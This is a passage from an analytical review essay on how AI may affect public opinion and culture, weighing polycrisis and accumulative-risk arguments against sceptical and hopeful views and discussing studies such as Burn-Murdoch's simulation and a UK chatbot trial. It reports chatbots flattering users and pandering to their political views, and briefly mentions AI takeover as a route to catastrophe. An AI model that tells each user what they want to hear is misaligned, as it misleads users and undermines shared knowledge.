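The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of Yang's co-authors, argues that many harms on the scale of a clogged consultation could together lead to a catastrophe. She distinguishes decisive risks, in which a single event such as an AI takeover causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, as Kulveit and colleagues quote her, smaller AI harms weaken a society's resilience until "a triggering event results in irreversible collapse". The trigger might be a shock that the society would have survived before those harms built up.

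*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks a related argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will make one another much worse, and the result will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The second claim implies that two harms occurring together would cause much more harm than the total they would cause separately.

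This could happen when different harms require the same limited help. For example, an agency that can deal with 100 emergencies a month could handle 60 caused by AI-assisted cyberattacks, or 60 caused by failures of AI systems in hospitals and power grids. If it faced both every month, it would fall behind by 20 a month and have a backlog of 240 after a year.

Bales describes other ways harms could reduce a society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality might cause unrest that weakens the state. Rich people might escape the worst effects, using private hospitals when public ones shut down, and so see little need to act. Disinformation might stop people from agreeing on what the problem is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes a similar point about epidemics and military crises, in which people must trust official messages for a response to work. It therefore argues that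 researchers should measure how false content affects coordination, rather than just how much of it there is.

From there, Bales sees three possible routes to existential catastrophe. Power could become extremely concentrated, people could hand most decisions to competing AI systems that pursue narrow goals, or a weakened society could fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthy one would have prevented. In each case, the decline of shared knowledge makes other dangers harder to stop, and Bales's argument does not require that decline to be a catastrophe in itself.

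Others would rate such a decline as less severe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. Their examples include democratic institutions that fail under sustained AI-powered disinformation. Such a failure would be existential rather than catastrophic if people could not rebuild the institutions afterwards.

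### Would people notice and correct the drift?

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that cultural loss, unlike the loss of a job, makes itself hard to notice. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changed a culture, people might want what it gave them.

This worry is important but very hard to test. If people's complaints are taken as evidence that culture is in trouble, and their contentment as evidence that AI has captured it, nothing could disprove the claim. Ordinary cultural change also alters what people want. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures, and few people who hold it feel that something was taken from them. They suggest tracking the share of popular content made by humans rather than AI, and Sahoo proposes a similar index. These would measure how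 much AI was involved in culture, but someone would still have to judge whether the involvement was harmful.

Sahoo also says that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but supports this only with a 2014 chapter on algorithms, which could not show what happened over the following decade.

People have noticed several AI problems and acted on them. Companies now usually adjust their chatbots to keep Sydney from reappearing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say the incentives behind the flattery remain. In 2024, after advertisements impersonating public figures spread on social media in Taiwan, the government convened 447 randomly chosen citizens in online groups. Parliament then passed a law based on their proposals, and the draft reports that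 impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Audrey Tang, who co-wrote the draft, was Taiwan's digital minister until May 2024. All of these problems were sudden and easy to see, so they are little evidence of whether people would notice and act on a change that takes thirty years.

Kulveit and colleagues give another reason to doubt that people would correct the drift. A company that refuses to automate may go bankrupt, and a country that refuses may fall behind its rivals, even if everyone involved understands where things are heading and dislikes it. This argument is persuasive for companies and armies, but less so for much of culture. A choir that refuses to sing AI-written music may find fewer listeners, but its members can keep singing for one another.

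Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider the objection that societies will adapt, as they did to printing and the internet. They answer that institutions may now have years instead of decades to adapt, and that AI could weaken the institutions that would do the adapting. The point about speed is strong, but the one about weakened institutions assumes part of what is in dispute, and they state it only conditionally.

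### How strong are the links?

How dangerous a feedback loop is depends on how large each loss is relative to the one before it. Suppose a scandal reduces public trust in a newspaper by one unit. Readers leave, the reporting gets worse, and trust falls by another half unit, then a quarter, and so on. The total loss approaches two units but never exceeds it. If each loss is *r* times the one before and *r* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*) units, which is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

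Kulveit and colleagues and Bales make a good case that harms can worsen one another, but they do not estimate how strongly. Bales acknowledges that one harm might instead prevent others, as when a dramatic AI accident leads to careful regulation, but sets such cases aside, along with AI's benefits, to study how things could go badly wrong. This approach is reasonable for identifying possible disasters, as an engineer does before a space launch, but it cannot show how likely they are.

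The history of tobacco fits both sides. The industry influenced politics and culture for decades, as Kulveit and colleagues say, but many governments eventually taxed cigarettes and banned advertisements for them, and smoking fell. Influence between the economy, the state and culture delayed these changes, and a great many people died as a result, but it later helped bring the changes about. That required scientists who could establish the harm and officials who could act on it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear that AI will make the work of such people harder.

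### The same mechanisms in reverse

Each of Yang's mechanisms could also improve knowledge. A persuasive chatbot can talk someone out of a false belief. A renter who relies on a good summary may end up better informed than one who relies on a neighbour's guess. A correction can spread through the same loop of posts and training data as an error. Yang and colleagues agree that AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", but they say this will not happen by default.

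In *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025), the outcome depends on whether people defer to what AI produces or question it and combine it with other ideas. Companies can influence how people respond. An assistant could put an opponent's case in terms its user would find reasonable, or admit uncertainty where the user feels none. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the market will favour such assistants, because people may prefer one that agrees with them. But people who use a chatbot for work or medical questions have a strong reason to want the truth, and a company that sells one product for every purpose cannot easily make it honest about medicine and flattering about politics.

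*AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly* describes tools that would trace a claim to its origins and gather the best arguments on each side, and suggests that feedback loops could improve shared understanding as well as erode it. But it suggests that most of the task may be getting people to want accurate beliefs. The renter, for example, could have asked her chatbot for the landlords' case at any time, but didn't.

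## The view that AI's effect on opinion and culture will be limited

Most people give politics little time, and sceptics doubt that AI will change this. They see a renter who could ask for the landlords' case but doesn't bother as a typical citizen. Many of these sceptics study elections or the media, fields in which researchers once overestimated persuasion. Early theorists pictured a broadcast as a hypodermic needle that injected an opinion into each listener. Later research mostly found smaller and less direct effects, such as influence over which issues people think about.

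### Cheap supply and scarce attention

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, the political scientists Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reinforce people's existing habits more than it changes how they understand politics. Even if AI use becomes widespread, they think most people will still follow little political news, and lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will be hard to produce.

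Americans describe their own habits in similar terms. Pew Research Center (2026) found that most believe citizens have a duty to be informed when they vote. Far fewer think following the news regularly is very important, and about half say they can stay informed without actively following it.

*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that making misinformation easier to produce might have little effect. Suppose a renter reads five posts about housing a week. If AI makes ten times as many posts available, she still reads five. More false posts would affect her only if she had wanted such posts and couldn't find them, or if they replaced something she now reads. But false stories are already plentiful and free, and the average internet user sees few of them. A small group reads most of them, typically people who distrust institutions or are strong partisans. Conspiracy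 theories are also easy to find online in every country, yet they are more popular in more corrupt ones. This suggests that demand matters more than supply, although people in corrupt countries may also have better reasons to suspect a conspiracy.

The argument works well for a stranger's post, which has to compete for attention, but less well for the summary at the top of search results, which most American adults say they read. If a search company can change what people see when they look something up, it doesn't need to make them more interested in political news.

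### Why better fakes might not persuade more people

AI can also make false content more convincing, or fit it to each reader. Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that either will make much difference. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades and still often use a real photograph with a false caption, because that works well enough. AI can also help reliable journalists. Since people see far more reliable content than misleading content, they estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news before misinformation gained more than reliable news did. AI makes personalised messages cheaper to write, but a campaign must still pay to deliver each one to the right person.

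*Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 essay that updates these arguments, adds evidence from political campaigns. It cites Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates.

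These results seem to conflict with the German and Russian studies, in which broadcasts moved votes by several percentage points. Competition may explain much of the difference, since American voters hear from both parties and have many other sources of news, while the German and Russian voters had few. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media. It is therefore good evidence that one more persuader in a competitive media market will achieve little, but not evidence of what would happen if a government or company controlled the whole market.

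The update also takes some possibilities more seriously. The 2023 paper mentioned only in a footnote, as speculation, that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them. In 2025, *Don't Panic Yet* discussed such relationships as one of six main worries, along with people's growing use of chatbots to find information. The 2023 paper also pointed out that language models held no direct information about their users. The update notes that ChatGPT and Gemini can now remember users' preferences, and that conversations with models have changed people's opinions in experiments.

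Its answer to the worry about chatbots as a source of news is that people already cope with mistaken friends and relatives. But ten friends will probably make different mistakes about rent caps, so the renter can notice that they disagree. If they all consulted the same chatbot, they might repeat the same mistake and seem to confirm it.

### Two exceptions

Nyhan and colleagues allow that AI could have larger political effects by helping actors who previously lacked the staff or money to monitor people and produce content. A provincial government that could never afford enough censors might use a model to read every local post, and a small party might make a professional-looking film. The effects could be good or bad, depending on who had lacked these resources.

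The other exception is state control over AI development, which could build a government's preferred account of events into the models. This is a large concession, because the claim that people are hard to persuade applies when they can choose among sources, and a state that shapes the models (or the text they learn from) can reduce that choice. Hadshar's fears about concentrated power are therefore compatible with much of the sceptics' evidence.

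### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach similar conclusions from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity. By "normal" they mean that even an important new capability changes society only after several slow steps. Companies must turn it into products, people must learn to use those products, and organisations and laws must adapt. Each step gives people a chance to prevent harm.

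Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticise laboratory tests in which participants lose little or nothing by changing their minds. In one such test, a model tried to persuade participants to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Success in that test does not show that a model could talk someone into a dangerous act.

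This point is more reassuring about fraud than about politics. Someone who hands her savings to a fraudster soon feels the loss, but a renter who is persuaded to change her mind about a rent cap loses nothing immediately, because her vote will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. Self-interest therefore gives people less reason to resist a bad argument about public policy than to resist a bad investment.

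The slow-adoption argument also doesn't fit chatbots very well. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a person can start asking a chatbot about politics immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan made a related distinction in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026. They wrote that they expected gradual effects on jobs because adoption is slow, but that this reasoning did not apply to misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change. Their case about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares.

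They have revised other parts of their position too. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observed that the widely predicted election manipulation had not happened, but that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots had surprised most observers. It concluded that nobody could say what AI's social effects would look like in three to five years. This uncertainty is an equal reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster and confident predictions that little will happen. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said the framework would hold unless there was a sharp break, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative and argued that institutions provide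 stability but need serious reform to keep doing their job.

Even the original essay listed concentration of power, the decline of the free press, loss of social trust and a polluted information supply among AI's likely harms. Narayanan and Kapoor think these harms are extremely serious, though unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They disagree with Hadshar more about the remedy than about whether power might concentrate. They want powerful AI to be widely available, and worry that tight central control would itself concentrate power.

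### Markets, bureaucracies and chatbots

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know. They object to thinking of the models as minds.

A price is their simplest example. A baker who sees the price of flour rise doesn't need to know whether a drought, a war or a strike caused it. The price condenses millions of decisions into one number, and it is useful because it leaves almost everything else out. Government statistics similarly condense facts about a population, and an election result condenses voters' opinions. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries "lossy", a computing term for compression that permanently discards detail. A language model, in their view, is a lossy summary of an enormous body of human writing, and it can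 also rearrange that writing on request. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a job application is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants, as well as the judgments of workers who rated the model's answers during training.

If a chatbot is more like a library than a scheming adviser, as this comparison suggests, there is less reason to fear that it will pursue political aims of its own. Societies have also adapted to earlier technologies of this kind by developing editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance for banking.

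Farrell and colleagues are less convincing when they say that larger models will not become agents. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter was reporting growing evidence that AI agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. A system can be a summary of human writing and still act, so the comparison with a library is less reassuring than it was. It still helps explain what happens when a renter asks a question and reads the answer.

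A chatbot asked about rent caps must leave out most of what people have written about them, and what it omits can matter as much as a false statement. Before 2008, for example, central banks followed a few key economic variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building, so their summary of the economy was misleading without anyone having to lie. A language model is also likely to be least accurate about situations that were rare in its training data, so a tenant with an unusual lease may get the standard answer to a different problem.

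Someone has to decide how AI models summarize what people have written, and Farrell and colleagues note that a few companies own the large models. They worry that these owners will take most of the gains at the expense of the people whose writing the models use. They do not predict small effects. They say that classing AI with print and markets, which helped transform whole societies, increases its potential impact. The laws and professions that restrained earlier technologies came from long campaigns by people inside and outside those industries. Courts and newspapers had to fight over what counted as libel, and there is no similar settlement yet on what a chatbot may leave out.

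### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Many people expected AI's effects to show up first in elections. Nearly half the world's population could vote in 2023 and 2024, and *Don't Panic Yet* collects the warnings made beforehand. One journalist wrote of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In a large survey of AI researchers, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information, and 79% about the manipulation of public opinion.

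*Don't Panic Yet* concludes that AI influenced national elections much less than familiar factors did, including politicians' own willingness to lie. Some deceptions did occur, such as the robocalls that imitated Biden's voice, but they did not cause the predicted upheaval. Some of the essay's reasoning dates from 2023, before most of these elections, which makes it more credible than an explanation invented afterwards.

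Campaigns also used AI less ambitiously than people had feared. After the 2024 American election, Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, reported that most campaign teams used it to draft emails and social media posts or to organise events. Many staff didn't know how to do more. This is weaker evidence about the future because staff can learn.

Kotran, who had once warned that deepfakes could set off a cascade of crises, cites a *New York Times* report from mid-October that campaigns had spent at least $137 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms. That is less than 1% of the more than $15 billion spent on the 2024 American elections, though 2024 was a presidential year and the midterm figure is a minimum. The spending shows that campaigns found AI useful, perhaps just because it was cheaper than a film crew, but not that the advertisements deceived anyone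 or changed any votes.

In a field report on the same campaign, Harvard's Ash Center said that by late October it had found "no standout stories of deepfakes significantly misleading" any particular group of voters, as Kotran quotes it. This is encouraging, but the search ended before election day, and a report of this kind can include only deception that somebody has noticed.

Voters' use of chatbots was also still limited. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters, in which 15% planned to get political information from chatbots, while 68% said they were likely to use news articles to learn about candidates. If chatbots influenced only that 15%, they would have to win over about one in 15 of them to raise a candidate's share of the total vote by one percentage point. That could decide a close race, but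 chatbots would have to favour one side consistently and be quite persuasive.

The sociologist Robb Willer's team found that AI-written political messages had small effects, but before the midterms he thought the greater danger might be division. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports his concern that foreign or domestic groups could use AI agents to flood social media and drive Americans further apart. Such a campaign might succeed without changing anyone's vote, so election results would be a poor way to detect it.

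### Influence that nobody would notice

The lack of scandals in 2024 and 2026 is good evidence against sudden, dramatic effects but very weak evidence against slow ones. A deepfake that fools thousands of people usually becomes news, but a chatbot that presents the tenants' case slightly better than the landlords', every day for years, probably does not. If the chatbot raised support for rent caps by half a percentage point a year, the change would take six years to reach the margin of error of a 1,000-person poll, which is about three points. Pollsters would then have to separate it from the effect of rising rents.

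Sceptics have some evidence that slow influence has limited effects. *Don't Panic Yet* describes an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. The campaign had only a small effect on who voted. Repetition can make false claims more believable in the laboratory, but this effect depends on whether people trust the source. When researchers repeated false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans became more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

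Both findings count against the idea that exposure wears down everybody's resistance. However, viewers know that an advertisement is trying to persuade them, while someone who asks a chatbot for advice may assume it has no side. If distrust protects people, they will be less protected from a source they trust. In a 2024 survey of eight countries, only 27% of respondents trusted generative AI for political news and information. *Don't Panic Yet* predicts that trust will grow as the models become more accurate. Users would be reasonable to trust more accurate models, but any remaining bias would then have more influence.

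The history of social media suggests that a lack of clear evidence of harm does not prove there is none. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it is extremely hard to attribute social harms to recommendation algorithms, and that the research remains contested after years of work. Two American elections therefore cannot settle the question for chatbots.

The possibility of hidden influence is not evidence that it exists, though, and people who fear it should be able to say what would reveal it. Researchers can randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and then compare their opinions with those of people who did not, as one eight-week field experiment has done. This could detect a gradual change that journalists would not notice. It would still miss part of any change that spread from users to everyone else, because the comparison group also reads posts, letters and news articles that other people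 wrote with a chatbot's help.

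## The view that chatbots spread expert knowledge and moderate opinion

The sceptics expect chatbots to leave public opinion roughly where it is, but a more hopeful group expects them to move it towards what experts believe and away from the extremes. The philosopher Dan Williams made this case in March 2026 in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits the essay with the word "technocratising", by which Williams means that social media took influence away from experts and chatbots are giving some of it back.

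### Why chatbots might favour experts

Williams argues that social media helped populists by showing voters that many other people held views which editors had kept off the air, and by making it easier to organise around those views. He does not think it helped them by "brainwashing the masses with viral fake news", as Roper quotes him in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* For example, a renter who suspects that foreign investors are behind every eviction can find thousands of people online who agree with her, and a politician looking for votes can find them too.

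According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the essay, Williams thinks chatbots have several advantages over human experts. A housing economist has no time to discuss one renter's street, and might make her feel stupid for asking. A chatbot can draw on much of the same research, answer her follow-up questions for hours and stay polite. People often reject expert advice because they resent the expert, and Williams thinks they will resent a machine less.

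He also thinks AI companies have a financial reason to be accurate. They hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence, and partisan or false answers would make the product less useful and could lead to lawsuits. Kotran adds that their most important customers are businesses, such as law firms and banks, which need reliable facts. Ordinary users then benefit too. For example, Kotran asked Claude about cold remedies for someone with diabetes and high blood pressure who takes three prescription drugs, and an emergency physician thought the answer sounded reasonable. Without a chatbot, that person would have to check each product's ingredients against both conditions and all three prescriptions.

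But customers can punish only the mistakes they discover. A lawyer who cites a case that a chatbot invented will learn of the mistake from the judge, while a renter may never learn that her chatbot overstated what economists know about rent caps. Business customers therefore give AI companies a good reason to get checkable facts right, but a weaker reason to be fair about disputed political questions.

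In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews describes the printing press and social media as "diverging" media because they give people access to more, and more varied, accounts of the world. He calls other media "converging", such as network television in the mid-1960s, when 90% of the American televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts. With so few competitors, no network gained much by being different. Matthews considers chatbots converging too, because companies train them on very similar collections of text and they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user supplies some context.

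His main example is an argument on X about the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis. When users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over, it said she had not. It told another user that the agent had not been justified in using lethal force. Many conservatives in the discussion disagreed, and Grok's owner, Elon Musk, is on the political right. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini give similar answers. However, while the question of whether Good was trying to run the agent over is mostly about what a video shows, the question of whether lethal force was justified also depends on the law and on what the agent could reasonably have feared. Several models could make the same mistake in judging that.

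Williams's view of chatbots is also in tension with the argument in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (Williams, 2025) that social media mostly revealed beliefs people already held. If so, a better source of information will not be enough to reverse social media's effects. Chatbots would have to change the minds of people who held those beliefs long before they used social media.

### The Financial Times simulation

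Later that March, in the *Financial Times* article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure which way chatbots push people. He had already used a large American survey, the Cooperative Election Study, to show that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media. He now compared the same tens of thousands of answers about policy and society with what chatbots said.

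According to a hostile but detailed account in UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch used language models instead of real people as the users. He gave half of them political views taken from the survey and the other half none, then had them discuss political subjects with each of the main chatbots. To estimate a user's opinion after the conversation, he took a weighted average of the user's starting position (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%).

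He found that every chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled them towards the centre-right, which moved most people rightwards but moderated hardline conservatives. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. The pattern held even when the chatbots had information about a user's politics.

Part of this result follows from the averaging. Suppose a scale for rent caps runs from −10 (strongest support) to +10 (strongest opposition). A tenant starts at −8 and a landlord at +8, 16 points apart. If a user starts at *u* and the chatbot's position is *c*, the user's new position is 0.8*u* + 0.2*c*.

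| Chatbot's position | Tenant afterwards | Landlord afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for both | −6.6 | +6.2 | 12.8 |
| −10 for both | −8.4 | +4.4 | 12.8 |
| −6 for the tenant, +6 for the landlord | −7.6 | +7.6 | 15.2 |

In the simulation, any two people who get the same answer end up 20% closer together, even if the answer is extreme. A chatbot that flatters both sides still brings them slightly closer, provided it is less extreme than they are. The formula does not allow for a landlord who becomes more certain of his view after an articulate chatbot mostly agrees with him. The simulation can show what positions the chatbots take and whether they take the same positions with everyone, but not how people react.

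UnHerd also objects to the 20% figure. Burn-Murdoch based it on a study in *Science* in which researchers told chatbots to persuade people, so the figure probably exaggerates the influence of a chatbot that is only answering a question. But UnHerd is wrong to accuse him of completely ignoring sycophancy, since he reports checking for it.

Another critic doubts the scale. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the left-leaning British blog From Arse to Elbow, describes an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on the social network Bluesky. The exchange led the blogger to believe that the survey data accentuated the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the far-left end of the scale was essentially Barack Obama's position. If so, some of what looked like moderation of the radical left was disagreement with ordinary Democrats.

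The blogger also distinguishes "expert" from "moderate". On climate change, journalists who wanted balance gave airtime to lobbyists and so presented a midpoint that few scientists accepted. A chatbot that followed the experts would have sounded one-sided, because the midpoint was misleading. Williams's argument is mainly about expertise, so evidence that chatbots are near the political centre does little to support it.

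Burn-Murdoch also found that people who post on social media are more likely than the general population to believe that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, while chatbots almost never agreed with such claims. This finding doesn't depend on the averaging or on how the centre is defined.

### What British voters learned

*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real people. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024.

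In the survey, 9% of respondents named chatbots as a place where they had found out about politics in the previous four weeks, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media. In response to a separate question about what they had used chatbots for, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, said they had asked about current affairs or political issues. Some people had evidently asked a chatbot about politics without counting it as one of their sources. The paper describes the 13% as looking for information relevant to their vote, but the question covered any British current affairs, so the share who were trying to choose a party may well have been smaller.

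Use has probably grown since. In a later survey reported by Spill, 20.3% of respondents said they found political information through chatbots. But 93% of respondents had used a chatbot, so they were probably keener on AI than the general public.

Among the British voters who had used chatbots for politics, 87% found them accurate, 62% found them politically neutral, and 47% thought a chatbot had influenced their perspective. Of that last group, 63% said the influence was in a liberal direction. Because people are poor judges of what has influenced them, the team also ran experiments.

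In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, picked at random, and rated the statements again. About half used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and the rest used a search engine. With a chatbot, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. With a search engine, the changes were 0.08 and 0.10. After statistical adjustment, Luettgau and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups, although chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes and search users in about 20.

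The trial gives good reason to doubt that chatbots were giving people false beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that chatbots and search engines are equally good. The team had decided beforehand to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, on a scale where the average benefit of doing research was 0.26. They estimated the difference at 0.02, but the range of plausible values, from −0.09 to 0.13, extended past both limits. Chatbots might therefore be a third less effective than that average benefit would suggest, or 50% more effective.

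A follow-up with 1,711 people tested different versions of GPT-4o. Some participants got a version that supported whatever they already believed, and others got one that argued for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed beliefs more than the ordinary chatbot did. That is encouraging, but the sessions were short and the researchers chose the topics, so the result may not apply to someone who has spent months discussing one grievance with the same assistant.

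The trial also measured participants' opinions. After doing research, they agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, and the shift was about the same size for chatbots and search engines. This matters for the debate over bias because a chatbot user whose views move to the left might have moved just as far by using Google.

Luettgau and colleagues reported no difference in "extremism", but they counted a change only when someone crossed the centre of the scale, which they put at 3.5, although the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. A move from 4 to 3 therefore counted, but a move from 7 to 5 did not, even though the person had become much more moderate. The study supports Williams's claim that people can learn from chatbots, but it does not test Burn-Murdoch's claim that chatbots draw people away from extreme views.

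The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". It adds that the study covered one country, one election and a handful of models, and that models change with each release. The study also left out models with a known political slant. Its comparison of chatbots with internet search is already becoming outdated, since most search engines now put an AI summary above their links.

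### Arguing with conspiracy theorists

Williams also cites evidence that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, beliefs that many researchers had thought argument could not change. In the best-known trial, published in 2024 by Thomas Costello and colleagues, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A chatbot then responded to those reasons, and on average the participants' belief weakened.

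This fits Williams's explanation well. Someone who thinks the shadows in a Moon landing photograph fall at the wrong angle wants those shadows explained, and a newspaper's fact-check may not mention them. A chatbot can explain them and then answer questions about the next photograph.

But the participants had agreed to the conversation, and the researchers had told the chatbot to argue against the theory. Outside a trial, believers have to raise the subject themselves, and they can ask the chatbot to help them defend the theory instead. A chatbot that is good at finding the arguments most likely to persuade a particular person could presumably also find them for a false belief, if its owner wanted it to.

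### Telling each side what it wants to hear

Matthews says sycophancy gives him more pause than anything else. If an assistant flatters each user differently, it no longer pulls everyone towards one account of the world. He admits he doesn't know, but he suspects that sycophancy affects a minority of users who have given the model a great deal of context, and that the threat of large payments to people who are harmed will push companies to correct it.

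*AI Pandering* (2026), a March preprint, suggests the problem is more common than that. It had AI-run personas with various political views talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The personas never stated their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it from the conversation. Depending on the persona's politics, both chatbots changed how much they agreed, how confidently they presented the same facts and which news sources they recommended. In 60% to 90% of conversations, they moved towards the persona's initial viewpoint. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for extreme personas. The chatbots sometimes went on to encourage real-world action in line with the persona's views.

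This result and Burn-Murdoch's could both be right, because the audit measured which way the chatbots moved, while Burn-Murdoch compared their positions with users' positions. Suppose a chatbot starts at −1 on the rent-cap scale and moves to +3 after ten minutes with the landlord, who is at +8. It has pandered to him but is still nearer the centre than he is. Similarly, a chatbot can decline to say that an election was rigged, but sound much less sure that it wasn't when talking to a user who thinks it was.

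The audit is a bigger problem for Matthews's claim about shared reality. If two neighbours ask about the same vaccine and get answers with different degrees of confidence and different newspapers to read, they have less in common than two people who watched the same broadcast in 1965. The effect was also strongest among extreme users, which counts against the hopeful view because they are the people chatbots are supposed to moderate. But the personas were machines, as in Burn-Murdoch's simulation, so the audit shows what chatbots tell people with different politics, not whether people believe it. In the British follow-up, which had human users, a deliberately sycophantic chatbot left them no worse informed than an ordinary one did.

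Future products may be designed to pander more. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* describes plans for "personalized alignment", in which a model learns each user's values, tastes and attention span and repackages information to suit them. Matthews's argument is based on how chatbots behave when they know little about the person asking, which will be the case in fewer conversations as assistants remember more.

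### One consensus and a few companies

If the hopeful account is right, and most people come to rely on chatbots that faithfully pass on expert opinion, a few companies would have epistemic control over a whole public. They would be steering it in the same direction, even if that direction were a good one.

Roper worries that AI companies will replace newspaper owners as gatekeepers and have less interest in holding powerful people to account. He cites Google, which has begun testing a feature that rewrites news headlines. Publishers objected that a headline is an editorial judgement. From Arse to Elbow is harsher, and argues that centrists like chatbots because chatbots push dissenting ideas to the margins, including some that will turn out to be correct.

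Matthews finds it reassuring that Grok, a model trained by Musk's company, does not express Musk's politics. The blogger replies that in Burn-Murdoch's results Grok leaned right and its American rivals leaned left, as one might expect from their owners. These observations are compatible, because an owner might be able to shift a model's average position without being able to dictate its answer about a particular video.

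Network television shows what can go wrong when a medium that brings opinion together settles on a narrow consensus. In 1961, CBS dismissed the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. Matthews notes that Smith could have said the same things on air a few years later without trouble. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) acknowledges that the networks fostered trust and agreement on basic facts, but says they also helped the government wage a war based on lies.

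Williams concedes much of this. He compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, in which specialists would gather facts and explain them to citizens. As Hvylya reports, Williams thinks Lippmann trusted experts too readily. Expert opinion is often biased or wrong, and chatbots that spread it could reduce the diversity of ideas in a society. If experts were right about 95 questions in 100 and the public about 70, people who followed the experts would be much better informed. But nearly everyone would be wrong about the other five questions, and fewer dissenters would point it out.

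Hvylya quotes him as calling his thesis "highly speculative" and saying that he bases it mainly on his own extensive use of chatbots. He expects an effect only "at the margin", because most people pay little attention to politics. He also thinks, and the sceptics largely agree, that giving voters an immigration policy closer to the one they want would probably do far more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in where they get their information.

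In *Power to the laypeople!*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) expects AI to weaken the authority of individual experts. He recalls Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and answered doubters by citing his own credentials. A patient can ask a chatbot what the trials found. Expert knowledge could then spread while experts lost some of their power, which would answer part of the worry about a new technocracy. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) hopes that citizens will check politicians in the same way, by comparing their claims with the evidence and their past statements. But citizens who want to check the company that built their chatbot would need a source that the company does not control.

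## How far can chatbots change political views in ordinary use?

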